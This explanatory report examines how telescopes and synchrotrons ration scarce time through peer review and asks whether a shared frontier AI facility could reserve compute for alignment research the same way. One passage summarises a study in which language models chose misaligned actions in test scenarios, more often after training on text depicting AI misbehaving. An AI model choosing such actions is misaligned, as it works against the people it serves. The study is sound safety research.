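# Peer-reviewed allocation of scarce facility time as a model for safety compute

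## Shared research facilities and the argument for copying them

Some scientific instruments, such as telescopes, supercomputers and synchrotrons (ring-shaped accelerators that produce intense X-rays), cost so much that many research groups have to share them. A team that wants to use one normally writes a proposal, and outside experts compare it with the others. Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024) describes the common procedure. External reviewers first read the proposals individually, then meet as a panel to rank or score each one. The facility's staff check that the work is technically feasible and does not duplicate something else. Astronomers call the panel a time allocation committee. Ranking proposals by their expected scientific value is called merit review, and the organisation that runs the instrument and controls its schedule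 is called the host.

AI research has a similar shortage. Training or studying the most capable models takes a lot of processing capacity, or compute, which is measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Companies own much of the most advanced capacity. Several writers have proposed a shared frontier AI facility, a national or international centre where research groups would train and study the most capable models on one pool of computers. Some groups would do alignment research, the main branch of safety research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Others would do capability research, which makes AI systems more capable, and would want the same chips. Telescope-style review is one possible way to protect the alignment researchers' access.

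### Why scientists share instruments, and why hosts rarely sell the time

Research facilities are shared because they are expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Past a certain point, physicists could make progress only with bigger accelerators, which became too expensive for research groups, then for universities, and then for small European countries, so governments pooled their money. This leaves many applicants for one machine, and someone has to turn a lot of them away.

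An auction would do that quickly, but it would give the hours to whoever has the largest budget. A research budget is a poor measure of an experiment's worth, because the results mostly become public knowledge that the experimenter cannot sell. The gap between budgets is extreme in AI. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips on which AI models run) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. These researchers would lose nearly every auction against a company that sells access to its models. Publicly funded hosts mostly award time for scientific impact instead, and many take proposals from anywhere in the world.

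Rich institutions still have an advantage under peer review, though. Allen and Taufer also report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the top tier of US research universities made up about 71% of users of the national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Winning resources takes staff time before any research begins, and some universities have far more of it to spare.

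Compute at least suits this kind of rationing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a host can shut a user out of a chip, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or trained models, and can easily measure what each user consumes. A host could therefore award and meter chip-hours much as an observatory does telescope time.

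### What an alignment project uses

A study from Geodesic Research, a small non-profit in Cambridge, England, gives a sense of the scale. Language models train on text that includes many stories and articles about AI systems deceiving people or seizing power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn such behaviour from these texts. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each trained on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Only the material about AI differed. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

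The team then tested each model on thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering lowered that rate to 31%, and the documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On a separate set of questions, for which the team had written no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51% on the first set but had no effect on the second.

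Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, a type of data-centre chip. A researcher with four such chips would wait about seven months for one run. Geodesic got its compute on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with roughly 5,000 comparable chips, where one run would take the whole machine about four hours. Limited compute still constrained the research. Tice and colleagues did not have enough to repeat the training from different random starting points, so it is unknown how much the percentages would vary by chance. They also chose to train several weak models rather than a few stronger ones, and weak models cannot attempt the long, tool-using tasks on which misaligned behaviour would matter most.

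The group needed more than chips. In the post announcing its wider programme, Geodesic Research says it has moved away from training models from scratch and mostly works on Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters that anyone may download. The group considers the model about as capable as o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It also relies on advisers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and on a research sponsor at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They tell the group which threats look pressing and how to design an experiment that a company would take up. Geodesic has no access to the companies' non-public information, and it calls working from outside "a genuine challenge". An alignment researcher arriving at a shared facility would therefore ask for chip-hours, a model worth studying, and staff who know how that model was made.

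### The proposals for a shared facility

People usually call such a facility a "CERN for AI", but the label covers very different things. A commenter under the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* cites a Simon Institute catalogue of 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. Some are meant to test models and others to build them. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers a growing coalition of companies and countries that would build secure datacentres together and speed up safety research.

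The most detailed European version comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its *CERN for AI* proposes an institution with trustworthy AI as its core scientific mission, €35 billion over three years, one hub for staff and one to five for computers. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a blueprint costing €30–35 billion, including about €25 billion for datacentres. Research programmes would cover four areas: foundational work on how models work and how to make them reliable, scaling work to build large models, applications, and hardware. Programme Directors with wide freedom to award grants would run the programmes.

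The blueprint's one rule about shares would reserve at least 25% of spending on compute and staff for foundational work, because resources might otherwise shift towards quick wins. This is close to a safety floor, a portion of compute that only safety research may use, but the foundational category also includes making models hallucinate less, which any company selling a chatbot would pay for anyway. Beyond the 25%, leadership would divide resources as it saw fit and rent out surplus compute to private firms. Petropoulos and colleagues give no rule for splitting chip-hours between two programmes in the same area or for deciding which runs first.

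Belfield's plan is larger and more openly strategic. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), a summary of the grant that funded it, describes a megaproject that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility. In the full version, the United States and its allies would build the computing cluster with the leading companies, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips to the partnership first. Belfield expected the cost of a frontier training run to rise from $10–100 million to $10–100 billion within a decade, which would leave few organisations able to pay for one alone. He also thinks the comparison with CERN has an important limit, because particle physics has few military uses and frontier AI has many. He would therefore exclude adversaries, and he expects the US government to take the main decisions after consulting its partners.

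He says almost nothing about how to divide the cluster. Users in member countries would reach the finished model through an online interface or through licensed organisations that hold copies of it. An alignment researcher could presumably send the model questions that way. The plan has no procedure for that researcher to request training hours, and it reserves no share for safety research.

### Share, selection and schedule

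Both gaps are easier to see when three decisions are treated separately: how much of the facility goes to a class of work (the share), which projects within that class get time (the selection), and when those projects run (the schedule). Merit review mainly settles the selection.

Suppose a facility has 100 million chip-hours a year and the host reserves 10% of them for safety research, enough for 500 runs like Geodesic's. If applicants ask for 30 million chip-hours, oversubscription (the ratio of time requested to time available) is 3:1, and a committee has to choose among them. If the host reserves only 1%, the committee can award just 50 runs, however well it chooses. Scheduling can also undermine a good selection, since an award made in March is of little use if a large training run has priority on the cluster until September.

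Isambard-AI illustrates the difference between setting shares and selecting proposals. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, most users apply through structured calls, where proposals are assessed for merit, impact and fit with national priorities. Companies in the government's Sovereign AI portfolio get dedicated access, which is a decision about shares made without a panel ranking proposals in an open call.

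If nobody reserves compute for safety research, its share is an unplanned result of which proposals are selected. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports around 1,000 projects in Isambard-AI's first year, and demand exceeded supply in every call. Geodesic's study shares the machine with work on inherited heart disease, Welsh-language models and sick cows. Geodesic's success is weak evidence that safety proposals win often, since the group credits a compute partnership with AISI, and such a partnership may matter more than a high score in an open call.

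### The case for copying the model

An alignment researcher inside an AI company has to get chips from managers who are also responsible for products and the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats safety research, capability research and customers as rivals for the same hardware, so that a gain for one is a loss for the others. The researcher can lose that competition month after month even if nobody is hostile to safety. Peer review moves the choice between projects from the line manager to outside experts with no stake in the launch date. They judge each proposal against criteria that applicants can read in advance, and the winner is awarded a stated number of hours. The host can still fail to provide those hours, but others will be able to see that it has.

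Peer-reviewed allocation can also give scarce time to people with no reputation. After the operators of the James Webb Space Telescope hid applicants' names from reviewers, students led 12% of the successful proposals in one year, up from 1–2%, according to Physics Today. This before-and-after comparison cannot establish that anonymity caused the whole increase. Access of this kind could help alignment research, some of which happens in small groups with no chips of their own. Geodesic argues that its position outside the companies lets it publish everything and recommend any method without a commercial interest in the answer.

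Another argument for peer review is legitimacy, which Belfield defines as a process that people widely accept as fair, appropriate or right and that spreads the benefits of advanced AI broadly. Governments that had spent tens of billions on a facility would need to explain to taxpayers and disappointed applicants why one team got time on it and another did not. They could point to a ranking by outside experts, a method scientists already know and often complain about, though they keep applying.

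All of this supports the conclusion that merit review of facility time would protect alignment researchers' access to what they need. The conclusion depends on five premises, all of which must hold.

1. The host sets an amount aside for safety research and honours it. An observatory has little else to do with its nights, whereas a frontier AI host may have paying customers and a next model to train. Gan's starting scenario gives 50% of compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. He also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which means that managers can move chips into safety research easily and can move them out again just as easily.

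2. Someone can tell which projects are safety research. A reserved share gives every applicant a reason to claim the label. Gan notes that outsiders can observe how much compute a job uses, and that cloud providers can see whether it trains a model or merely runs one, but separating safety from capability research is harder. Honest safety work can also make models more capable. Geodesic wants companies to build its methods into their training, so its experiments double as product development for somebody.

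3. Peers can rank safety proposals well. Even in established sciences the middle of the list gives trouble. Alison Hatt, a consultant who interviewed staff at a dozen user facilities, told Physics Today that hosts should accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest. Alignment researchers disagree about which lines of work matter at all, which may make for a very large middle.

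4. Decisions come in time. Alam (2025), in slides on the UK's national AI computing resource, warns that another group can overtake a project while its authors wait for a supercomputing allocation, since calls can be annual. The slides set a target of days to weeks between idea and access.

5. An award brings the model access that the work requires. An astronomer who wins a night gets the sky along with the telescope. A researcher who wins chip-hours may get only chips. Chatham House argues that a CERN-like body studying frontier safety would need privileged access to the companies' models, their training data and other material on how they were designed. A facility that trained its own models could grant this itself, but security pulls the other way. Petropoulos and colleagues would put their most sensitive programmes in the hands of in-house teams with very limited outside collaboration,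 and the models there may well be the ones that an outside alignment researcher most needs to examine.

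## How telescope committees award observing time

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) is an infrared space observatory, a joint project of NASA and the European and Canadian space agencies. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs its science programme and invites proposals once a year. In the fifth round, astronomers asked for 99,782 hours and received 8,009 (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz 2026, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*). A shared frontier AI facility could face demand on this scale, so this section follows a proposal through the whole process.

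### One proposal's path through JWST

A team might want 40 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope to study the atmospheres of several planets outside the Solar System. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) published the telescope's Cycle 5 call for proposals on 1 August 2025, and most teams had to submit by 15 October. It received 2,930 proposals, then a record for any major observatory.

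A proposal can be disqualified for breaking the rules before anyone judges its science. According to STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026), the official summary of the results, reviewers reported 183 possible breaches, and STScI disqualified 75 proposals, issued warnings for 54 and cleared the other 54. Of the disqualified proposals, 26 had changed the template, fonts or margins, 22 had exceeded the page limit and 22 had revealed who wrote them, with some breaking more than one of these rules. After the disqualifications, 2,855 proposals remained.

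The review is dual-anonymous, meaning that reviewers do not know who wrote a proposal and applicants do not know who reviewed it. The planet team must leave out names, and it also cannot describe earlier papers as its own, mention a collaboration it belongs to or say that the data will go into a student's thesis. Panels look at the team's expertise only near the end, and only for the top-ranked proposals, according to STScI's *Discussion Panelists*. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs large telescopes in Chile, also withholds information about the team until late in the review. Under ESO's *Step by step guidelines for the review*, panels can see names, publications and a team's record with ESO's telescopes only after they finish ranking, and only if they ask.

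Alignment research might be harder to anonymise, because the field is small and some groups are known for particular methods. According to ESO's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)*, some astronomy teams cannot hide who they are however carefully they write, though reviewers who think they have recognised a team are often wrong.

STScI next sorts the proposals by subject and size. There are eight subject categories, and staff moved 395 proposals out of the category that their authors had chosen, to find better-matched reviewers. Size determines what kind of review a proposal gets:

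| Size | Hours requested | Who reviews it | Accepted | Hours awarded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Small | up to 20 | External panels, which never meet | 105 | 1,116 | 1 in 9.6 |
| Small | over 20, up to 50 | Discussion panels, which meet online | 70 | 2,409 | 1 in 14.2 |
| Medium | over 50, up to 130 | Discussion panels, which meet online | 40 | 3,054 | 1 in 11.3 |
| Large | over 130 | Executive Committees, which meet in person | 10 | 1,430 | 1 in 11.1 |

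The planet team's 40-hour proposal is in the Small class, which had the worst odds. It goes to one of 18 Discussion panels, which had 191 members in total. Another 322 people sat on the External panels, and the chairs and vice chairs brought the whole committee to 550.

Reviewers received the proposals on 12 November and had until 9 January to grade them. *JWST Cycle 5 Discussion Panelist Orientation* (Peeples, Valenti and Levy, 2025) describes the procedure. Only some panel members read each proposal at this stage, and two of them, the primary and secondary reviewers, prepare to lead the discussion. Each reader gives three equally weighted grades: one for the proposal's importance within its narrow field, one for its importance outside that field, and one for whether the plan is feasible and really needs JWST. In past surveys, reviewers reported spending 30 to 45 minutes on a proposal on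 average. Most are not specialists in the exact topic, and STScI tells them to judge what is on the page rather than what they know from elsewhere.

Panels discuss only the proposals whose preliminary grades place them in the top 30 to 35%, although a member can ask to discuss one that ranked lower. The remaining proposals, roughly two-thirds of the total, are usually rejected based on grades from a few reviewers who read them individually.

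The JWST panels met online for four days in early February 2026. Members discussed each proposal still in contention and graded it again, and the average of the new grades gave a ranked list. A panel can still change the order afterwards, for example if one topic has crowded out the others. To move a proposal up from fourteenth place, members compare it with the thirteenth and vote, then with the twelfth, and so on. Anyone with a conflict of interest over either proposal leaves the discussion, so comparing only adjacent proposals keeps absences down. Panels can compare proposals from anywhere on the list only when the science is so similar that JWST should perhaps do just one of them.

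Reviewers may apply for time in the same round, sometimes to their own panel. In STScI's summary, 7 of the 28 proposals that panel members sent to their own panels succeeded, compared with 18 of the 215 they sent to other panels. The numbers are small, and panel members may write better proposals in their panel's subject. A safety panel would probably have more of these cases, since many of the qualified reviewers would also be applicants.

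The panels advise STScI's director, who makes the final allocation of time and funding, according to the institute's *JWST Peer Review Guide*. The director reviewed the Cycle 5 recommendations on 5 March, and STScI announced the results on 13 March. It accepted 254 proposals, or 8.9%. Of these, 225 were the ordinary observing programmes in the table, and most of the rest were projects to analyse existing data.

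Technical review comes last, so staff don't have to check about 2,600 plans that will never run. Specialists check whether JWST has already made a team's observations, and may change how the team carries them out. The Cycle 5 programme began on 1 July 2026, eight and a half months after the deadline. A winning team may have to wait much longer, because some targets are visible only at certain times of year. About 20% of the telescope's time in the Cycle 5 year will go to observations left over from earlier cycles, and some Cycle 5 observations will also run late.

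Of the 240 people leading accepted proposals, 111 had never led a JWST programme before. This fits the earlier argument about applicants with no reputation, although a high share of newcomers is less surprising for a telescope in only its fifth cycle than it would be at an older observatory.

### How the hours reach the panels

Before a panel can draw a line under its list, someone has to decide how many hours it may award. Merit offers little help with this. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, argue that there is no rational basis for deciding whether a definitive study of quasars matters more than one of exoplanets. STScI gets around the problem by making each panel's hours proportional to the time that applicants request from it. If H hours are available, and applicants ask for R hours in total and Rᵢ hours from panel i, then that panel's allocation is

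Nᵢ = H × Rᵢ / R.

Take three panels that have 600 hours to share, and suppose every proposal is Small:

| Panel | Hours requested | N | 2N | Hours approved within N | Size of the next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exoplanets | 3,000 | 300 | 600 | 290 | 45 |
| Galaxies | 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 195 | 40 |
| Solar System | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 85 | 30 |

Each panel goes down its list, adding up the hours, until the next proposal would take it past N. According to STScI's *Final Ranking*, whether that proposal gets time depends on what is left elsewhere. Here the three panels have 10, 5 and 15 hours left over. STScI pools these 30 hours and hands them back out, aiming for similar success rates across subjects. Only the Solar System panel's next proposal is small enough to fit. Panels must not rearrange their lists to use up the hours themselves, or, in STScI's words, "play tetris".

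The panels keep ranking down to 2N because the first list often changes. If the staff discover that one of the approved 40-hour galaxy proposals duplicates a programme approved by another panel, they can drop it and give the hours to the next galaxy proposal without calling the panel back.

Each Discussion panel also gets a separate allocation, M, for Medium proposals, so that it does not have to give up several Small proposals every time it wants a Medium one. A Medium proposal can draw on M only if it ranks above the N line, and the panel cannot use what is left of M for Small proposals. In one of STScI's examples, a panel has 210 general hours and 160 Medium hours, and it ranks two 100-hour Medium proposals above the line. The first takes 100 Medium hours, and the second takes the remaining 60 plus 40 general hours.

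The proportional rule is simple and lets astronomers avoid an argument they could never settle. Its weakness is that a subject's share depends on how much time its researchers request. If Solar System astronomers doubled their requests to 2,000 hours and no one else changed theirs, their panel's allocation would rise from 100 hours to 171. The Exoplanets panel would lose 43 hours and the Galaxies panel 29, however good their proposals were. The rule also gives no extra time to a subject with an unusually strong year.

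Dividing time in proportion to requests would be a serious problem for a shared AI facility. Suppose safety groups request 10 million chip-hours and capability groups request 90 million. Safety research gets 10% of the machine. If the capability groups then plan bigger models and request 270 million, the safety share drops to 3.6%, although the safety groups' needs haven't changed. This can happen even if nobody inflates a request. A host could reasonably use the proportional rule to divide a minimum share reserved for safety among different kinds of safety research, but it would have to set the size of that share some other way. Observatories also keep some hours out of the competition, such as the guaranteed time they give to teams that build instruments.

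### Review by the other applicants

Panels become overloaded when applications grow faster than the supply of willing reviewers. Merrifield, an astronomer, started thinking about alternatives when he had three weeks to assess 113 proposals for ESO. At 20 minutes each, they would fill a working week, and several days of panel meetings would follow. He also doubted that anyone could compare the first proposal fairly with the last. He and Saari, an expert on the mathematics of voting, suggested distributed peer review, in which every team that applies must review a set of other teams' proposals, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications.

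The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio telescope in Chile, was the first observatory to award most of its time through distributed peer review. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) describes that round, held in 2021, in which 1,016 reviewers assessed 1,497 proposals. Each team that submits a proposal names one member as its reviewer. Students can serve if they have a mentor with a doctorate. Software matches reviewers to proposals by keyword and screens out conflicts such as recent collaborators and colleagues at the same institution. In 94% of the 2021 assignments, the proposal matched a field in which the reviewer had claimed expertise or could be assumed to have it.

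A reviewer gets a set of ten proposals for every proposal their own team submits, though ALMA (2025) limits each person to three sets. ALMA's *Distributed Peer Review* (2026), a briefing for reviewers, advises them to allow two or three days for each set. Within four weeks, they rank the ten proposals in each set from 1 (strongest) to 10 (weakest) and write comments on each proposal. In an optional second stage, they can read the other reviewers' anonymous comments and change their own ranks.

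ALMA discards each proposal's worst rank and averages the rest. Say ten reviewers give a proposal the ranks 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Dropping the 9 lowers the average from 3.4 to 2.8. ALMA then puts the averages from each scientific category on a common scale and merges them into one list. In 2021 it averaged all ten ranks. Donovan Meyer and colleagues tested what would have happened if ALMA had dropped both the best and the worst rank, and found that most proposals would hardly have moved but eight would have shifted by more than 100 places.

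ALMA's staff fill the schedule from the top of the ranked list. They also have to consider the weather, the arrangement of the dishes, the position of each target in the sky and the time due to each partner region, so a well-ranked proposal can lose out to one ranked below it.

If teams fail to submit their reviews, ALMA may disqualify their own proposals, and ESO rejects them automatically. The threat seems to work. In 2021, reviewers returned 1,492 of ALMA's 1,497 sets of reviews on time, and after a short grace period ALMA rejected only one proposal for missing reviews.

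ESO also sends each reviewer up to ten proposals, but it uses grades from 1 (outstanding) to 5 (unsuitable) and combines them into one score. It will not schedule anything graded worse than 3. A good proposal in an exceptionally strong set of ten gets a poor rank, whereas a grade depends on how strict the reviewer is.

Merrifield and Saari wanted to reward good reviewing as well as punish its absence. They proposed asking reviewers to predict how the community would rank the proposals, and then comparing each reviewer's list of m proposals with the order of the same proposals in the final ranking:

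Q = 1 − (sum of the differences in rank) / (m²/2, rounded down).

A reviewer's score, Q, is 1 if their ranking matches the final order and 0 if it is exactly reversed. With four proposals, a reviewer who swaps the top two and gets the others right has rank differences that add up to 2, out of a maximum of 8, so Q is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Applicants with a high Q would move a few places up the list, and those with a low Q would move down.

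ALMA's and ESO's rules contain no such bonus, and Donovan Meyer and colleagues point out that it could penalise honest differences of opinion. That penalty would matter even more in alignment research, where someone who thinks most of the field is working on the wrong problem would have to vote against their own judgement or accept worse odds for their own proposal.

Applicants review their competitors' proposals, so a dishonest one could mark down the good ones, and this is another difficulty for a small field. At ALMA it would achieve very little, because each reviewer ranked ten proposals, under 1% of the 2021 total, and supplied only one of the about ten ranks each proposal received. In a call with 40 alignment proposals, a reviewer who ranked ten would see a quarter of the competition. ALMA's conflict-of-interest checks would also leave far fewer eligible reviewers in a field this small.

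### Why large requests still go to panels that meet

ESO uses both panels and distributed review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Under the earlier arrangement, applicants reviewed requests for less than 16 hours, which were about half of all proposals but only 20% of the time (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues 2025). For Period 117 (May 2026 to April 2027), ESO received 1,285 valid proposals. Panels reviewed 30% of them, which made up 76% of the requested time (ESO 2025). The average panel request was thus about seven times as large as the average request in distributed review. ESO now sets the cut-off after the deadline, so teams cannot trim a request to choose their reviewers.

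Large requests warrant more attention partly because mistakes on them waste more telescope time. In JWST's Cycle 5, the average Large award was 143 hours and the average Very Small award about 11, so one bad Large award wastes about as much time as 13 bad Very Small ones. Large projects are also more complicated, and ALMA requires a management plan for its Large Programs (Hsieh 2024). A reviewer who misunderstands a long proposal may need another reviewer to point out the mistake in discussion. Donovan Meyer and colleagues list the lack of discussion among the main concerns about distributed review. In ALMA's second stage, reviewers can read each other's comments, which helps somewhat, but they can't ask or answer questions.

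Reviewers also tend to prefer short requests when they see them alongside long ones. ESO has found a "systematic negative attitude" towards larger requests and warns its reviewers about it. A separate panel for large projects at least compares them with one another.

Committees can meet to discuss large requests because there are few of them. In ALMA's twelfth cycle, a committee of 18 members and a chair reviewed 43 Large Program proposals, with written assessments from 79 outside experts, and ALMA scheduled six. ALMA receives too many proposals to review them all this way. ESO's *Record Number of Proposals Submitted for ALMA Cycle 13* (2026) reports 1,843 proposals for the following round, of which only 48 were for Large Programs.

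In 2021, ALMA used distributed review instead of panels for requests below 25 hours on its main array. It now does so for requests below 50 hours. Its experience so far supports the change, since ESO's *Comparison of Panel Review and Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that the two methods produce statistically consistent outcomes.

An AI host would have to decide what counts as a large request. With the earlier example's safety floor of 10 million chip-hours, one of Geodesic's training runs would use 0.2% of the floor. The same fraction of JWST's 8,000 hours is 16 hours, a Very Small request that would be reviewed without a meeting. Geodesic's comparison of four models would be equivalent to 64 hours, a Medium request. If the floor were only 1 million chip-hours, the same study would use 8% of it, several times the threshold for Large. A host that reserves less compute for safety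 research will therefore have to put more of its proposals through the slowest and most expensive kind of review.

### After a rejection

Most rejected proposals are good. In *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*, De Becker (2026) roughly estimates that only a few per cent of proposals in a typical call are weak, about as many are excellent, and the other 80 to 90% are good or very good. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz also say that Cycle 5 left out many excellent proposals that reviewers liked.

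Rejected teams usually revise their proposal and try again. If the planet team lost, STScI would tell it which fifth of the ranking it fell into and send it comments from the panel. ESO tells teams which quarter they fell into and passes on every reviewer's comments unedited. Teams that STScI disqualifies are told only the reason. The planet team would then have about six months until the next JWST deadline, at the end of September 2026. Submitting several nearly identical versions would not improve its chances, because STScI would disqualify all of them. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz also mention that the people who led the most proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted.

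Another option is to apply to a less crowded telescope. De Becker puts oversubscription at 2 to 5 for ESO's Very Large Telescope and 1.5 to 3.5 for the Gemini telescopes. Time at some national and university observatories is even easier for their own members to get. But a JWST proposal has to show that the work needs JWST, so the teams with the strongest case for using it tend to have the fewest alternatives. An alignment team whose experiment requires a frontier model would also have few alternatives.

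The team can also use data that JWST collected for another team. Observatories commonly let the winning team keep its data private for a year, then release the data to everyone. Data from 2,275 of the Cycle 5 hours, 28% of the total, have no private period. STScI also funds research on archived data and accepted 24 such projects in Cycle 5. An AI facility could similarly give losing teams access to the models and training records that winning projects produce, where security allows.

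A team that does apply again may face more competition. STScI's *JWST Observer News* reports that Cycle 6 attracted 3,639 proposals, 24% more than Cycle 5. Applicants requested 138,460 hours, about 18 times the 7,700 available. The planet team could clearly improve its proposal by following all of its reviewers' advice and still have a smaller chance of getting its 40 hours.

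## How synchrotrons and X-ray lasers divide beam time

JWST mostly observes for one team at a time, but a synchrotron can serve dozens of teams at once. Electrons circle a large ring at almost the speed of light and give off intense X-rays wherever magnets bend their path. The X-rays leave the ring through channels called beamlines, each leading to a laboratory equipped for one family of measurements, such as finding the structure of a protein or watching a battery degrade. *Generic Rolling Access to Synchrotron Radiation Facilities* (Dey, Bagschik and colleagues, 2025) counts about 30 large synchrotrons worldwide. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble, France, has 45 beamlines, according to *How EBS changed what science is possible*, a 2026 talk by its director of research, Martinez-Criado.

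An X-ray free-electron laser fires electrons down a straight accelerator and then through a long row of magnets, which makes them emit X-rays in step. The pulses are short enough to record atoms moving during a chemical reaction. The machine can usually feed only a few instruments at once, so there is less time to share. The Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS) in California encourages teams to design experiments that can run at the same time as others, according to its *Proposal Review Process*.

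Facilities award beam time in eight-hour shifts. In 2023, teams asked ESRF for 27,456 shifts and received 14,223, an oversubscription of 1.9:1, compared with about 12:1 in JWST's Cycle 5. The average successful proposal got about 14 shifts, or just under five days. The odds vary a lot within one facility because a team competes only for the beamlines that suit its experiment. In the first half of 2026, the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley granted 94% of the shifts requested on one infrared beamline but 27% on a beamline for studying surfaces, according to its *General User Proposal Score Statistics*. Chips are more interchangeable than beamlines, but an AI facility could get similar queues for one popular model, or for the few engineers who know how to work with it.

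### The routes to beam time

Most academic teams apply through a standard call. ESRF's *Proposal Types & Deadlines* gives 2 March 2026 as the deadline for one of the year's two calls. The review panels met in late April, and successful teams get beam time between August 2026 and February 2027, five to twelve months after the deadline. ESRF's 13 panels of outside experts, each covering a group of similar beamlines, grade and rank proposals much as telescope panels do. Member countries pay for the facility, so ESRF's *Proposal Review* also lists national balance as a criterion.

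The Advanced Photon Source (APS), a synchrotron near Chicago, calls for proposals three times a year. Panels score each proposal and recommend a number of shifts. Software then makes a first allocation from the scores, the teams' preferred beamlines and the shifts available, and a committee adjusts the result. A team that doesn't get time can request it again without writing a new proposal. According to the APS's *Concepts, Definitions, and Help*, the proposal's score improves by 0.2 after each unsuccessful cycle, up to a total of 0.4. A good proposal that narrowly misses the cutoff therefore has a better chance in the next cycle, whereas a rejected JWST team has to start again.

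The Advanced Photon Source (APS) also has several routes outside the standard call, and its *Comprehensive APS Beam Time Access Policy* (2022) limits most of them. The table compares these routes with those at ESRF and PETRA III, a synchrotron in Hamburg.

| Route | Share or size | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard call, APS | What other routes leave of general users' 50–80% of a beamline | Outside panels, then an allocation committee | Three calls a year |
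| Rapid access, APS | Set for each beamline every cycle | Beamline staff | Within the current cycle, if there is room |
| Rolling access for structural biology, ESRF | One project or a few | Review panel | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Group allocation, ESRF | Normally up to 18 shifts per half-year | Panel and management approve the group, whose members choose the projects | One approval, then regular time for 2 to 4 years |
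| Partner time, APS | Up to 30% of a beamline | Outside panel and advisers, then APS management | Three calls a year, for up to 3 years of time |
| Staff time, APS | 20% of a beamline | The staff's group leader | Requests at any time |
| Director's time, APS | Up to 5% of a beamline | APS management | Three deadlines a year |
| Paid access, PETRA III | By contract | Facility staff, with no outside review | About two weeks on some beamlines |

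Some of these shares come out of others. Suppose an APS beamline has 100 shifts to give out. Staff get 20, and general users get the remaining 80. If APS management promises 30 to a partner, a team that develops new equipment or brings in new users, the general users' share falls to 50, the lowest the policy allows. Beamlines in a scheme for quick industrial measurements set aside about 5 of those 50, and the director can take another 5. That leaves at most 40 for the standard call, and rapid access and multi-year projects also come out of those 40. A safety floor could shrink in the same way if the host counted its own staff's projects or emergency requests towards it.

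Outside institutions pay to run some beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), a synchrotron. Until recently, they could keep 75% of the time for their own members and staff. The APS's *BES Light Source Partnership Model* (2023) requires most of them to give general users at least half, starting when the synchrotron reopened after an upgrade. The partners' own members can also compete for that half. Industrial and national security partners, the kinds most likely to help pay for a frontier AI facility, negotiate the general users' share separately.

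### Shorter waits

Dey and colleagues put the average wait between submitting a proposal and getting beam time at nine months where there are two calls a year, and six months where there are three. For experiments that can't wait that long, Diamond Light Source, the UK's synchrotron, offers rapid access on some beamlines. On one of these, I05, a successful team typically gets 24 hours and never more than 72, according to Diamond's *Rapid Access for Beamtime on I05*. At the APS, beamline staff choose among rapid requests themselves and later have to justify the scientific impact of their choices. This is faster than convening a panel, but it gives the staff a lot of discretion.

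PETRA III is testing a way to shorten the wait for everyone. On five beamlines, teams can submit a proposal on any day of the year. Outside reviewers have two weeks to rate it. A panel meets every month to settle doubtful cases and compare new proposals with earlier ones, and it always discusses requests for more than 21 shifts. The proposal then joins a ranked list that staff update every week. Under the trial's starting rules, staff can fully book the next two months, up to 70% of the two months after that, and up to 20% of the following two. The unbooked time leaves room for strong proposals that arrive later. Proposals that don't get a slot within six months are rejected.

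Dey and colleagues expect this to cut the usual academic wait to about two months, including review. Their evidence is a simulation with 450 invented requests over 730 days. With one set of booking rules, the better-ranked proposals got time within 40 days and 2% of the beam time went unused. More aggressive rules cut the wait to 15 days but left 3.3% unused. Neither wait includes review, and about 30% of the longer sessions had to be shortened by a day or split up. The invented requests totaled only about twice the available time. At JWST's level of demand, most proposals would expire before getting time, however quickly the reviewers worked.

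### Group allocations

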